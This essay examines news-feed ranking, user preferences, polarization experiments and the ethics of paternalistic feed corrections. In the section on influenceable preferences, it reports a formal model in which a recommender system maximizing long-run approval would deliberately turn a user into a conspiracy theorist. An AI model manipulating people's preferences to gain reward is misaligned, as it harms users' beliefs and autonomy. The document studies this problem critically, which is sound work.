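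Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two ways to tell which kind of feed a platform has. The platform can ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. In the example with p at 0.9, Ruth wanted to see five posts but saw fourteen, and the difference of nine measures how strongly the feed hooks her. The platform can also ask how satisfied users are after visits of different lengths. With the same numbers, Ruth gets the most from visits of about nine posts, and any visit longer than 21 posts leaves her worse off than not opening the app. Regret is useful to measure but would be a poor target, because a user who never visits has nothing to regret.

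The remedy for weak self-control is to let people choose their own restrictions. Ruth could set a limit, turn off autoplay, or ask the platform to stop showing her outrage stories after ten at night. In the model, a scheduled break is an item that is neither valuable nor hard to put down. It can help a good deal if the feed hooks people, but otherwise does little. These measures don't override Ruth's considered judgment, because she asks for them herself.

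The model isn't backed by data, and it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. That assumption is plausible for the outrage story. It helps much less if someone objects to Ruth's liking for agreement, because she doesn't regret it. A feed with p at zero would still give her newspapers that agree with her if those are what her reflective self values.

### What friends read

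Suppose Martin and nine other members of his union branch all read the same mediocre newspaper and know of a better one. Each gets one point for every other member of the group who reads the same paper, and three extra points for reading the better one. Martin now gets 9 points. If he switches alone, he gets 3. If all ten switch, each gets 12. Everyone would gain from switching together, but nobody switches because anyone who did so alone would lose points.

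Asked in a survey which paper he wanted, Martin would truthfully name the mediocre one. Finding out that his choice depends on his friends would require asking what he would read if they read something else. Friends' shares alone are weak evidence of this dependence. More than half of the participants in the Facebook experiment usually came to follow news pages after seeing someone share a post, but many may have clicked to follow a page and then forgotten about it. That would be friction, and those people would readily drop the page if offered the chance, whereas Martin would keep his until his friends dropped theirs.

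An offer to the whole group might get Martin to switch papers, though better articles or a button won't. The platform could ask each member privately whether he would switch if most of the others did, and tell them all once enough had said yes. If they said no, the platform would learn that they like the paper or like arguing about it. Either way, Martin keeps his wish to belong, because the offer would change only which paper the group reads.

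### Settled values

Some preferences pass all of these tests. Grace would still want her feed if she could easily change it, if she chose in a calm moment, if nobody she knew could see what she read, and if she had good articles from the other side to compare. She can also explain why she wants it. Together, these are the best evidence that a preference expresses a settled value, but none is enough alone. The 29% of people who changed nothing when the Facebook researchers gave them the buttons may include some like Grace, but also some who were rushing to finish the survey.

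*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers. The shallowest contains wants of the moment. Below it are goals that people pursue as means to an end, then commitments to being a certain kind of person, and finally abstract values such as security or benevolence. Ruth's tap on an outrage story belongs to the shallowest layer. Martin's loyalty to his branch lies much deeper, and he would feel that trying to change it meant trying to change who he is.

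If a settled value isn't defective, a platform should only offer reasons and accept the user's answer. It could tell Grace that a new study counts against her view and ask her once a year whether she still wants the same feed, but it would have no grounds to make the feed harder to keep. The man who enjoys his opponents' humiliation is different because his preference is malicious as well as settled. Buttons, limits and group offers won't change it, so anyone who wants to stop satisfying it has to defend overriding it.

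### When a feed changes what people approve of

A feed can also produce the values that a platform later finds settled. Imagine two copies of Ruth who start with the same mild liking for agreement. After a year on a feed that confirms everything she believes, one finds other newspapers unreadable, while the other, after a year on a mixed feed, finds her old newspaper childish. Both say the year did them good. If later approval justified the mixed feed, it would also justify the confirming one.

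*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem, in which a person evaluates each event by the standards she has at the time, and the system's actions can change those standards. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. After three rounds the system is 100 points ahead of where it would be if it had left him alone, and its lead grows every round. A system that maximizes Bob's approval at each moment will therefore convert him if it looks at least three rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time have roughly this objective.

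Judging the change by whether Bob later endorses it makes the problem worse, because it gives the system an incentive to make him approve by whatever method works. His original objection no longer counts, and converting him produces a net gain after a single round. Retrospective approval is still attractive as a test because people often do understand their interests better in hindsight.

Requiring the consent of Bob's earlier self protects him if he starts out as a skeptic. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system has to keep him one, even if he begins to doubt the theories on his own. Similarly, a feed that served only the wishes Ruth had at twenty would work against any change in her preferences that came from what she has learned since.

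Following a person's earlier wishes can also lead to a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him at it. Similarly, a reader might resolve in January to start reading an hour of foreign news every night, and by March dread the hour. A feed that held her to the resolution would be following a wish she no longer has.

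Requiring the person to endorse the change both before and after it happens avoids each of these failures, since the skeptical Bob refuses beforehand and the unhappy poet complains afterward. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which every version of the person the system could bring about must like its policy at least as much as having the system do nothing. The system should then pick a passing policy for which no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest. They worry mainly that doing nothing will often be the only policy that passes. That result is right for Bob, but it would deny Ruth a mixed feed that she dislikes now, even if she would be very glad of it in a year.

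Doing nothing is also hard to define for a news feed, because some post has to come first. Showing posts in the order they appeared may come closest. But the posts would still come from pages Ruth follows, many of which she follows because of the feed's past recommendations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice.

Requiring only two endorsements, one before and one after, is less restrictive, and it becomes more workable if the platform asks beforehand about the process instead of the result. Ruth doesn't want a mixed feed, but she might agree to try one for a month. We could trust her verdict at the end if she knew how the platform had chosen the articles and could return to her old feed with one tap. Bob could get the same offer, but he would probably refuse a month of posts chosen to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues say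 that their model can't directly represent preferences of this kind, about whether and how to be influenced.

But a trial can itself change preferences. According to Kanwal and Tran, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A month of any feed might make Ruth a little fonder of it. Returning her to the old feed for a while before asking her would help. Elster's test uses the same method to separate learning from adaptation.

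Users' approval alone can't settle the matter, however often the platform asks for it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit influence that seems sinister or influence that seems welcome, depending on the story around them. Bob's −100 followed by a series of +100s would also fit a student who hates the first week of a statistics course and is grateful for it afterwards. The two cases differ in how the change came about, since the student can check the proofs, while Bob came to believe the theories because the system kept showing them to him. Kanwal and Tran accordingly want changes in people's values to be "epistemically grounded" as well as endorsed on reflection. That requirement is reasonable, but it introduces a standard of good evidence that doesn't depend on what Bob approves of, before or after the change.

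The Facebook experiment does well on the test of two endorsements. Participants stated their ideals a week before they saw the buttons, chose the pages themselves, and kept nearly all of them. Four weeks later, those who had re-chosen their pages trusted the news in their feeds slightly more than the control group. But they had formed their ideals after years of using Facebook. If a decade of recommendations had moved Ruth to the left, she would have marked an ideal further to the left, and the buttons would have helped her reach it.

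## Does showing people opposing views help them?

A platform that corrects Ruth's feed for her own sake needs some reason to think she will end up better off. That could mean several things:

- She knows more about politics.
- More of her beliefs are true.
- She feels less hostile toward the other party.
- Her opinions are more moderate.
- She is glad afterward that she saw the opposing posts.

Showing people opposing views can help them in one way and fail to help in another. Suppose a new tax will cost the average household $100 a year. Ruth's party says $100 and the other party says $500. If a month of the other party's articles moves her estimate to $300, she has become more moderate but less accurate. She might also come to like her opponents better without learning anything about the tax, or learn a lot about it but hate the experience.

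Affective polarization is hostility toward the other party. Most of the experiments on it use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers often measure affective polarization as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), so an experiment that narrows it by one degree undoes a year or two of growth.

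### Adding opposing views

Opposing views might make Ruth hold her own more firmly. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a random selection of respondents $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages and identifying an animal whose picture the account had posted and then deleted.

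Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative, on a seven-point scale, than those who didn't. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but chance could explain the change. For Republicans who answered every question about the messages correctly, Bail and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.60 points. Only 53 Republicans did this, and the estimate is larger mainly because the researchers attributed the whole group's shift to them, so it is weak evidence that people moved further the more they read.

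The scale came from ten questions about policy, so it could show that some Republicans moved away from the other side's positions, but not whether they knew more or less than before. The messages came from prominent people, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues could not rule out that participants were reacting to those people, or to seeing more politics, rather than to the opposing views.

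News outlets had a different effect. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) surveyed 37,492 Facebook users, who also shared which outlets they followed. Levy randomly offered them four liberal outlets to follow, such as MSNBC, four conservative ones, such as Fox News, or none. About half of those who got an offer followed at least one outlet. Nobody paid them to read anything, and Facebook's software selected which of the outlets' posts they saw.

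About two months later, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties was slightly smaller, by 0.58 degrees, among those offered opposing outlets than among those offered outlets from their own side. For people who accepted the offer, Levy estimates a difference of 0.97 degrees. But the offer did not measurably change people's opinions on issues in the news, such as the Mueller investigation.

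Levy suggests that people learned the reasoning behind the other party's position but still rejected the position. In the model Levy proposes, an opinion is a weighted average of several beliefs, and the parties give those beliefs different weights. People dislike a party more when its position is far from the one they would expect, given the party's priorities and their own view of the facts.

In an invented example, Ruth scores a tax from −10 to 10 on what it does for poor families and on what it does for small shops. She gives poor families a weight of 0.9 and shops 0.1, while the other party gives poor families 0.1 and shops 0.9. She thinks the tax scores 10 for poor families and 0 for shops, so her overall score is 9. Applying the other party's weights to her own scores, she expects that party to give the tax a 1. It gives −6, seven points lower than she expected, and this looks to her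 like spite.

Then Ruth reads that the tax will force some shops to close, and lowers their score to −6. Her own overall score falls only slightly, from 9 to 8.4, but she now expects the other party to give the tax −4.4, which is 1.6 points from its real position. A survey of her opinions would show almost no change, although she has learned something about the tax and no longer thinks her opponents are spiteful. The model is consistent with Levy's results, though other explanations might be too.

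In a 2019 version of the study, Levy calculated that a Facebook feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the gap by 3.76 degrees, nearly as much as it had grown between 1996 and 2016. Levy got that figure by scaling up a two-month effect to a far larger change in what people see, and advises caution about it.

### Learning from the other side

The best evidence that people can learn from opposing news comes from television. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) used viewing data to find regular Fox News viewers and paid some of them to watch CNN for a month. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the researchers offered 304 of the 763 participants $15 an hour, and those 304 watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September 2020. On quizzes about what they had seen, they answered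 an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

Broockman and Kalla described the results in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Compared with the viewers they hadn't paid, those who watched CNN were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots. They were also less likely to believe that Donald Trump's campaign was taking significant precautions against the coronavirus at its rallies. They rated Trump about 3 degrees lower, but the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

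The viewers became both more moderate and more accurate, at least on the ballots. But Broockman and Kalla found that each network reported less of what embarrassed its own side or flattered the other, which they call partisan coverage filtering. CNN, for example, was far less likely than Fox to cover Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalize relations. Participants who watched CNN also watched less Fox, and they learned less of what Fox covered. Someone who switched networks would partly be exchanging one set of omissions for another, so Ruth would do better to add an opposing source than to replace her own.

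The viewers also became more likely, by 0.20 standard deviations, to disagree that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. They could see for themselves what Fox had left out, and this kind of evidence can correct misplaced trust in a friendly source. Their opinion of CNN did not change. *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022) also found that distrust of opposing outlets can persist. After a week with a news portal that featured the other side's outlets, Democrats became less inclined to think that Fox News was unfair, but Republicans did not change their minds about MSNBC.

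Ruth is unlikely to benefit as much from a corrected feed as the Fox viewers did from watching CNN. They had said in advance that they were willing to watch it for money, and they had a quiz to pass. A platform can show Ruth an opposing article, but it can't easily make her spend six hours a week on the other side's news.

### Showing less from one's own side

A platform could instead demote posts from people and pages that share Ruth's politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested this with 23,377 American Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. Academics and Meta staff ran the study together, but Meta could not block publication.

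Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources in people's feeds from 54% to 36%. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, and the share from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%. They found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization, how extreme people's politics were, and belief in false claims. They could rule out an effect of more than 0.12 standard deviations on each.

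The treatment was weaker than it appears from the percentages. Participants saw about 51 fewer posts a day from their own side and about 16 more from the other side, but only about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees is political. If that held for these posts, participants lost three or four political posts a day from their own side and gained about one from their opponents. They still got news from television, friends and other websites. They also became more likely to respond to each like-minded post they still saw, and less likely to respond to each opposing one.

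*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, replaced the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram with reverse-chronological order for three months. It found no significant change in political knowledge or polarization either. Chronological order is an imperfect correction, though. On Facebook it showed people less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences, but on both platforms it showed them more untrustworthy content.

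The algorithms may already have changed some people's politics before these results were collected. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their policy priorities and views on current events. The researchers found no such effect for people who switched the other way.

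The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users followed these activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. If something similar had happened on Facebook before 2020, switching off its algorithm for three months would not have undone it. To reverse the effect, a platform would have to get people to reconsider whom they follow, as the buttons in the Facebook re-choice experiment did.

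Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed opinions but had no effect on affective polarization in either direction. The outlets in Levy's experiment reduced affective polarization without changing opinions. A researcher who measured only opinions or only polarization would have missed the effect in one of these experiments.

### Removing hostility

Adding opposing views to a feed and removing hostile posts from it are separate changes, although people who complain about one-sided feeds often object to hostility too. Adding insults from the other side can make a feed more balanced but angrier. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from users' stated preferences was calmer but more one-sided.

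In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much hostility appeared in people's X feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more hostile posts to other participants' feeds for the next week.

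Among the 727 participants in the first experiment, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party at the end than those whose feeds stayed the same. Among the 529 in the second, those who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were nearly as large as the effects, but the two separate experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions. People who saw fewer hostile posts were also about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when asked while scrolling, but this difference had worn off by the final survey.

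The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added came from the participants' own political side, and participants became colder toward their opponents after reading them. Ruth's feed could do the same to her without showing her any posts from opponents, and removing the hostile posts could help without adding opposing ones. But deciding what to remove requires judging more than rudeness. One of the eight features was biased evaluation of politicized facts, and a platform that demoted posts for that would have to decide which evaluations are biased.

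Stray and colleagues tested five new feed rankings in a single experiment. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either applied one of the rankings to their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or left the feeds alone. One ranking promoted posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. A second did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, for example by showing a liberal group taking a conservative position. A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

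On average, the rankings made people feel warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own, narrowing the gap on the thermometer by 1.5 degrees. The table shows the effects of three of the rankings in standard deviations. The last column combines four survey questions about people's recent experiences on the platforms.

| Change to the feed | Affective polarization | Users' experience |
|---|---|---|
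| Promote constructive posts and demote hostile ones | −0.042 | Not significant |
| Insert news from across the spectrum | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | Not significant | −0.064 |

Demoting hostile posts and promoting constructive ones reduced polarization about as much as inserting news did, without clearly making users worse off. Inserting news did worse on whether people were glad afterward. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they note that the inserted posts came from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow and may have displaced posts they valued. In the re-choice experiment, by contrast, Braghieri and colleagues found that people who had picked new outlets for themselves were more satisfied with the news on Facebook. Having that choice is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the experiments differ in too many ways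 to prove it.

Even the ranking that inserted news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of it. Together with the null results from the 2020 studies, this gives little reason to expect that correcting Ruth's feed would make her better informed. But Braghieri and colleagues cite several studies in which the accounts people followed affected what they knew. Rearranging a feed may affect knowledge less than following a new source, or paying attention to one.

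### People who want the hostile posts

A correction may also drive away the people it is meant for. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalized feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and kept the usual algorithm for another 6 million. Kalra then counted the "toxic" posts people saw, meaning political posts that attacked or threatened minorities, mainly Muslims.

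People with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts over a month and spent 35% less time on the platform. Those who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment had the largest drop in exposure, 49%, and reported spending more time on other apps. Those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 a month instead of 10, since a random feed shows everyone some of what other people like.

When people with the random feed came across a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it. Kalra concludes that they sought out what the algorithm no longer gave them. A survey that could have detected a change of five percentage points found no difference in political attitudes. The random feed also removed the cooking videos and songs people came for, so the fall in use overstates how much use would fall if only the toxic posts were removed. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which left the rest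 of the feed in place, people spent about as much time on X as before. Stray and colleagues' rankings slightly increased time on X but reduced it on Facebook and Reddit.

### What publishers would do

All these experiments changed what some people saw while publishers went on writing for everyone else. Imagine a website whose posts reach 100,000 people. An angry headline gets clicks from 5% of them and a calm one from 3%, so the angry headline brings 5,000 visits and the calm one 3,000. A researcher gives 1% of those people a feed that hides angry headlines six times out of ten. The angry headline still brings 4,970 visits, so the editor has no reason to change it. If the platform did the same to everyone's feed, it would bring only 2,000 visits, and the editor would do better with the calm one.

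Kalra's experiment covered 2 million people, but they were only 1% of the platform's users, so creators' incentives didn't change. An experiment like this can measure how people react to a different selection of existing posts, but not how they would react to what publishers would write, or what friends would share, if everyone's feed were ranked differently. Ruth's friends kept their old feeds, so they would have kept passing her the same stories.

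Stray and colleagues expect these indirect effects to add to the benefits. People who are less polarized share less polarizing content, and there is evidence that creators adapt to what algorithms reward. Politicians might adapt too. Broockman and Kalla argue that when voters don't hear about their own side's failures, its politicians have less incentive to do well. That incentive might grow if millions of Fox viewers learned about those failures, though a few hundred are too few to change it.

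The indirect effects could also be harmful. Editors might learn to express contempt in words that the software rates as constructive. Opposing outlets guaranteed a place in Ruth's feed would have less need to write anything she might want to read. And if one platform corrected every user's feed, users who wanted the hostile posts back might move to a competitor, and their favorite publishers might follow.

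Six months would also be too short to find out whether publishers would become calmer and more accurate, since a newspaper may take years to change its staff and style. If they did, Ruth would benefit even if the platform left her own feed unchanged, because the articles she already chooses would be better.

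## When is correcting a feed paternalistic?

Even if a platform's correction would leave Ruth better off, she could complain that nobody had asked her. People who make this complaint often call the correction paternalistic. Whether they are right depends on why the platform made the change and on what paternalism is, which philosophers dispute.

### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin sets out a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*. A person acts paternalistically toward someone else when three conditions hold:

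- Interference: what he does limits her liberty or autonomy.
- No consent: she has not agreed to it.
- Motive: he does it only because he believes it will be good for her.

A doctor who hides a diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress meets all three conditions. The patient need not have refused anything, since she may not know the doctor is hiding something. Users are often in the same position, because a platform can change how it ranks posts without them noticing.

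It is less clear that a platform interferes with anyone by reordering a feed. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to another of his children, with instructions to use it in her interest. The daughter has no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with her liberty or, on most accounts, her autonomy. Ruth also has no legal claim to see a particular article at the top of her feed, and she can still search for it if the platform demotes it.

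*Epistemic Paternalism Online* (Castro, Pham and Rubel, 2020) defines paternalism without requiring interference. It uses a looser definition from Ryan's *Paternalism* (2015), under which someone acts paternalistically toward another person if he acts irrespective of what he believes her wishes to be, and only because he judges that this will or may make her better off. Epistemic paternalism aims to make her better off in what she believes. This means that her beliefs on some question that interests her improve in at least one respect, such as the proportion that are true, and get worse in none.

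Their main reason for the change is an example from Ryan. A mother knows that her son's new apartment has no smoke alarm. He would agree that he should get one, but he would never get around to it, and he is too proud to let her buy it if she asks. So she buys one without asking and offers it to him. He can refuse it, so she hasn't limited his freedom, but she still seems to be treating him paternalistically.

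Donohue (2023), in *Click‑Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, objects that the looser definition covers too much. Suppose a driver stops at a red light only because the pedestrian in front of her will be better off if she doesn't hit him. She doesn't care about the law or her own safety, and she would stop regardless of what he wanted. She meets both conditions of the looser definition, but it would be odd to call her paternalistic.

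The driver is a good counterexample to the looser definition, but Dworkin's fails to cover the mother, who seems paternalistic. The mother is getting around a decision she expects her son to make, while the driver isn't getting around any decision by the pedestrian. *Internal and External Paternalism* offers a definition that can capture this difference. It still requires interference, but it counts interference with someone's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty. By that standard, a platform acts paternalistically if it moves an article down because it expects Ruth to choose it and thinks she shouldn't, even though she is free to look for it elsewhere.

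### Mistakes about facts and disagreements about goals

People who accept some paternalism disagree about how far it should go. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in another encyclopedia entry called *Paternalism*, describes the soft position as the view that paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice of action is not substantially voluntary.

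Paternalists can correct people's means or their ends. If a man steps out of a window because he thinks he will float, stopping him corrects his means, since he doesn't want to fall. If he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, stopping him corrects his ends. Dworkin calls someone who would correct only means a weak paternalist, and someone who would also correct ends a strong paternalist.

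Ruth might read a newspaper because she wants to understand the tax and wrongly thinks the paper is accurate. A platform that ranked a more accurate paper above it would be correcting how she pursues her goal. If she knows the paper's record and reads it because she enjoys being told she is right, the same change would be correcting the goal itself.

A soft paternalist can support correcting Ruth's clicks, or survey answers she gave in a hurry, but has no grounds for overriding her considered judgment, because that judgment is informed. Overriding it for her own good is hard paternalism. It will also nearly always mean correcting her ends, because information and reflection will already have removed most of her mistakes about means. Much of the evidence that seems to favor correction supports only soft paternalism. For example, the mistaken forecasts that Dorison and colleagues corrected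 are a reason to inform Ruth but not to overrule her.

### Was Click-Gap paternalistic?

Philosophers have tested these definitions on a real change to Facebook's ranking. In April 2019, Facebook announced a signal called Click-Gap (Rosen and Lyons 2019, *Remove, Reduce, Inform*). Facebook looked for sites that got far more clicks from its users than the number of links to and from other sites would suggest. It took this as a sign of low quality and ranked links to those sites lower.

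Suppose two sites each get 50,000 clicks a day from Facebook, but thousands of other sites link to the first and only a dozen link to the second. Click-Gap would count against the second site. The rule applied worldwide. Meta removed it from its list of demotions in July 2025, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, and gave no reason.

Castro and colleagues argue that Facebook's Click-Gap was epistemic paternalism, though permissible. As evidence of the motive, they cite Mosseri (2017), who wrote in *Working to Stop Misinformation and False News* that false news makes the world less informed and that technology companies, teachers and others share a responsibility to address it. Teachers often ignore students' wishes for the sake of their education, and Castro and colleagues think Facebook did much the same. They add that Facebook would have kept Click-Gap even if users hadn't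 welcomed it, because the public and governments were pressing the company to act.

This evidence is weak. Mosseri wrote two years before Click-Gap. He began by saying that people want to see accurate information, so he evidently thought he was giving them what they wanted. He also said that false news harms the community and erodes trust, which are reasons to fight it even if it doesn't harm the individual reader.

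Facebook's explanation of Click-Gap also appealed to users' wishes. Its *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) lists the signal among the company's responses to complaints about spammy content. A later guideline, Meta's *Links to Domains and Pages with High "Click-Gap"*, justifies the signal by saying that people "have told us they do not like" low-quality content. A company has an obvious interest in describing its decisions this way, and some users presumably liked the sites Facebook demoted.

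But the argument has a problem even if the company's account is wrong. If Facebook would have ignored users' wishes because governments were pressing it, then it wasn't acting just for its users' good. The pressure therefore helps show that Click-Gap meets one of Castro and colleagues' conditions, but makes it less likely to meet the other. Donohue also thinks it very unlikely that the company acted only to make users better informed.

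Click-Gap restricted publishers more clearly than readers, so it could also be classified as what Dworkin calls "impure" paternalism, in which someone restricts one group to protect another. A ban on manufacturing cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers. It is still paternalistic, because smokers who know the risks accept them. Readers who know that a site is unreliable and enjoy it anyway are like those smokers. But readers who mistake a hoax for news have not accepted any risk, so protecting them is more like protecting customers from fraud. Click-Gap affected both kinds of reader, and was paternalistic at most toward those who knew the site was unreliable.

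### Could anyone reasonably reject it?

To decide whether Click-Gap was permissible, Castro and colleagues borrow a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A change is permissible if nobody it affects could reasonably reject it. They compare two other things Facebook did without asking:

- In 2018 it stopped apps from automatically reading details of events that users attended or hosted. This inconvenienced some users and developers, but it protected other people's private information, so nobody could reasonably reject it.
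- In 2012 it hid some positive posts from some users and some negative posts from others, to see whether emotions spread. The 689,003 people in the experiment could reasonably reject this, because Facebook used them without giving them a chance to consent and had little reason beyond curiosity.

Castro and colleagues think Click-Gap resembles the restriction on apps. They argue that seeing less false news didn't harm users, and that Facebook wasn't using them as experimental subjects. They also think Click-Gap didn't threaten users' autonomy, since most people want their beliefs to be accurate. A slight change to the ranking would probably not change the mind of someone determined to oppose vaccines whatever the evidence. Publishers could still post what they liked. Castro and colleagues weigh these small losses against the serious harm to people who fall ill because false stories discourage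 vaccination.

The argument is convincing when applied to readers but less so when applied to publishers. Castro and colleagues describe the publishers who lost out as purveyors of fake news, but Click-Gap did not check whether any article was true. Suppose a volunteer runs an accurate website about her town, and her neighbors all find it through Facebook. Her traffic would look as skewed toward Facebook as a hoaxer's. She could reasonably reject a rule that treated her like a hoaxer, at least if Facebook gave her no way to appeal. Donohue raises a similar worry, that Click-Gap may favor mainstream news over small publications, but sets it aside.

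The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Castro and colleagues cite a fall of roughly 75% in the sharing of fake news, but that fall followed a different policy, a 2016 ban on advertisements for fake news. Their weightiest reason, preventing disease, concerns many people besides the reader, so it would count in favor of Click-Gap even if Facebook ignored the reader's own good. Click-Gap may well have been permissible, then, but that would not show that Facebook may act paternalistically.

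Their defense of Click-Gap also doesn't justify a feed that corrects Ruth's taste for agreement. Click-Gap targeted falsehoods that pass for news, which hardly anyone wants. Ruth could reasonably reject a change that demoted accurate articles because they agreed with her, if she knew they were one-sided and wanted them anyway.

### Whose decision is it?

Donohue thinks the argument about motives gives companies bad advice. For example, an ethics committee at a fictional Meta might be considering Click-Gap. If the policy is objectionable because it aims at users' good regardless of their wishes, the committee could remove the objection by persuading the company to stop caring about users and adopt the same policy for profit.

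Castro and colleagues can reply that they never told companies to avoid paternalism. They too think autonomy, freedom and well-being should determine whether a policy is acceptable. Donohue answers that there was then no point in asking whether the policy was paternalistic.

Whether a correction is paternalistic affects how much Ruth's refusal should count. If a platform changes her feed only for her benefit, her refusal is a powerful objection, since nobody else stands to lose if the feed is left alone. If the platform changes it to protect her neighbors, her refusal carries less weight.

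In Donohue's view, paternalism is wrong because someone makes a decision that belongs to another person, or lies in that person's "sphere of legitimate agency". A mother can rightly insist that her young son wear a coat when it is 16°F outside. If she also insists on a blue coat instead of an equally warm red one, she oversteps, even if she believes blue is better for him. She ignores his wishes for his own good in both cases, so neither her motive nor her disregard for his wishes can explain the difference.

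Donohue argues that decisions about a news feed belong jointly to the company, its users and society. Facebook influences what an enormous number of people believe. Users depend on it for things they can't get elsewhere, such as contact with some friends, and their contributions helped make it successful. Donohue concludes that users have a legitimate complaint about their lack of say over the ranking as a whole, but not about Click-Gap in particular. Because no arrangement of the feed is the natural one, the complaint applies just as much to the ranking Facebook used before Click-Gap.

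A platform that ranks by clicks has also decided what Ruth sees without asking her, and that decision is harder to defend if the platform made it for profit. Yet critics of paternalism tend to ask for a justification only when a platform departs from ranking by clicks.

Donohue's account is incomplete, as Donohue acknowledges, because it doesn't explain how to divide a decision that belongs to several parties. One natural way is to divide it by who bears the consequences. Ruth would have the strongest claim to decide what she reads for her own enjoyment, while society would have a stronger claim than Ruth to decide whether a false story about polling places reaches 50,000 voters. But this brings back the distinction between Ruth's own good and other people's, which Donohue had hoped to avoid.

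### Does it help to call the correction a nudge?

A platform might hope to avoid the dispute by correcting the feed gently. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a "nudge" as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or making one much more expensive. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level.

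Campbell (2022), in *Nudging and Social Media*, argues that a platform may nudge users if it would be willing to defend the nudge publicly, if users can easily defy it, and if it leads them toward something good for them. Some nudging is unavoidable, because options have to be arranged somehow, like food in a cafeteria. Campbell objects that social media companies nudge people toward things that are bad for them, such as too many hours online or, for some girls, content that promotes eating disorders. The same techniques could steer people toward what is good for them.

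Dworkin thinks nudges of this kind usually aren't paternalistic, since they don't interfere with anyone's liberty. He suggests that their defenders could replace the word "paternalism" with "benevolence" and lose nothing important. But a feed differs from a cafeteria in ways that make it harder for a correction to meet Campbell's conditions.

In the cafeteria, Ruth can see the cake on the lower shelf and reach for it, but she can't choose an article she doesn't know exists. Campbell grants that putting the unhealthy food in a separate room down the hall would make the nudge harder to defy. An article in 400th place is like food in a separate room that Ruth doesn't know about. Moving an article from first place to second is much more plausibly a nudge.

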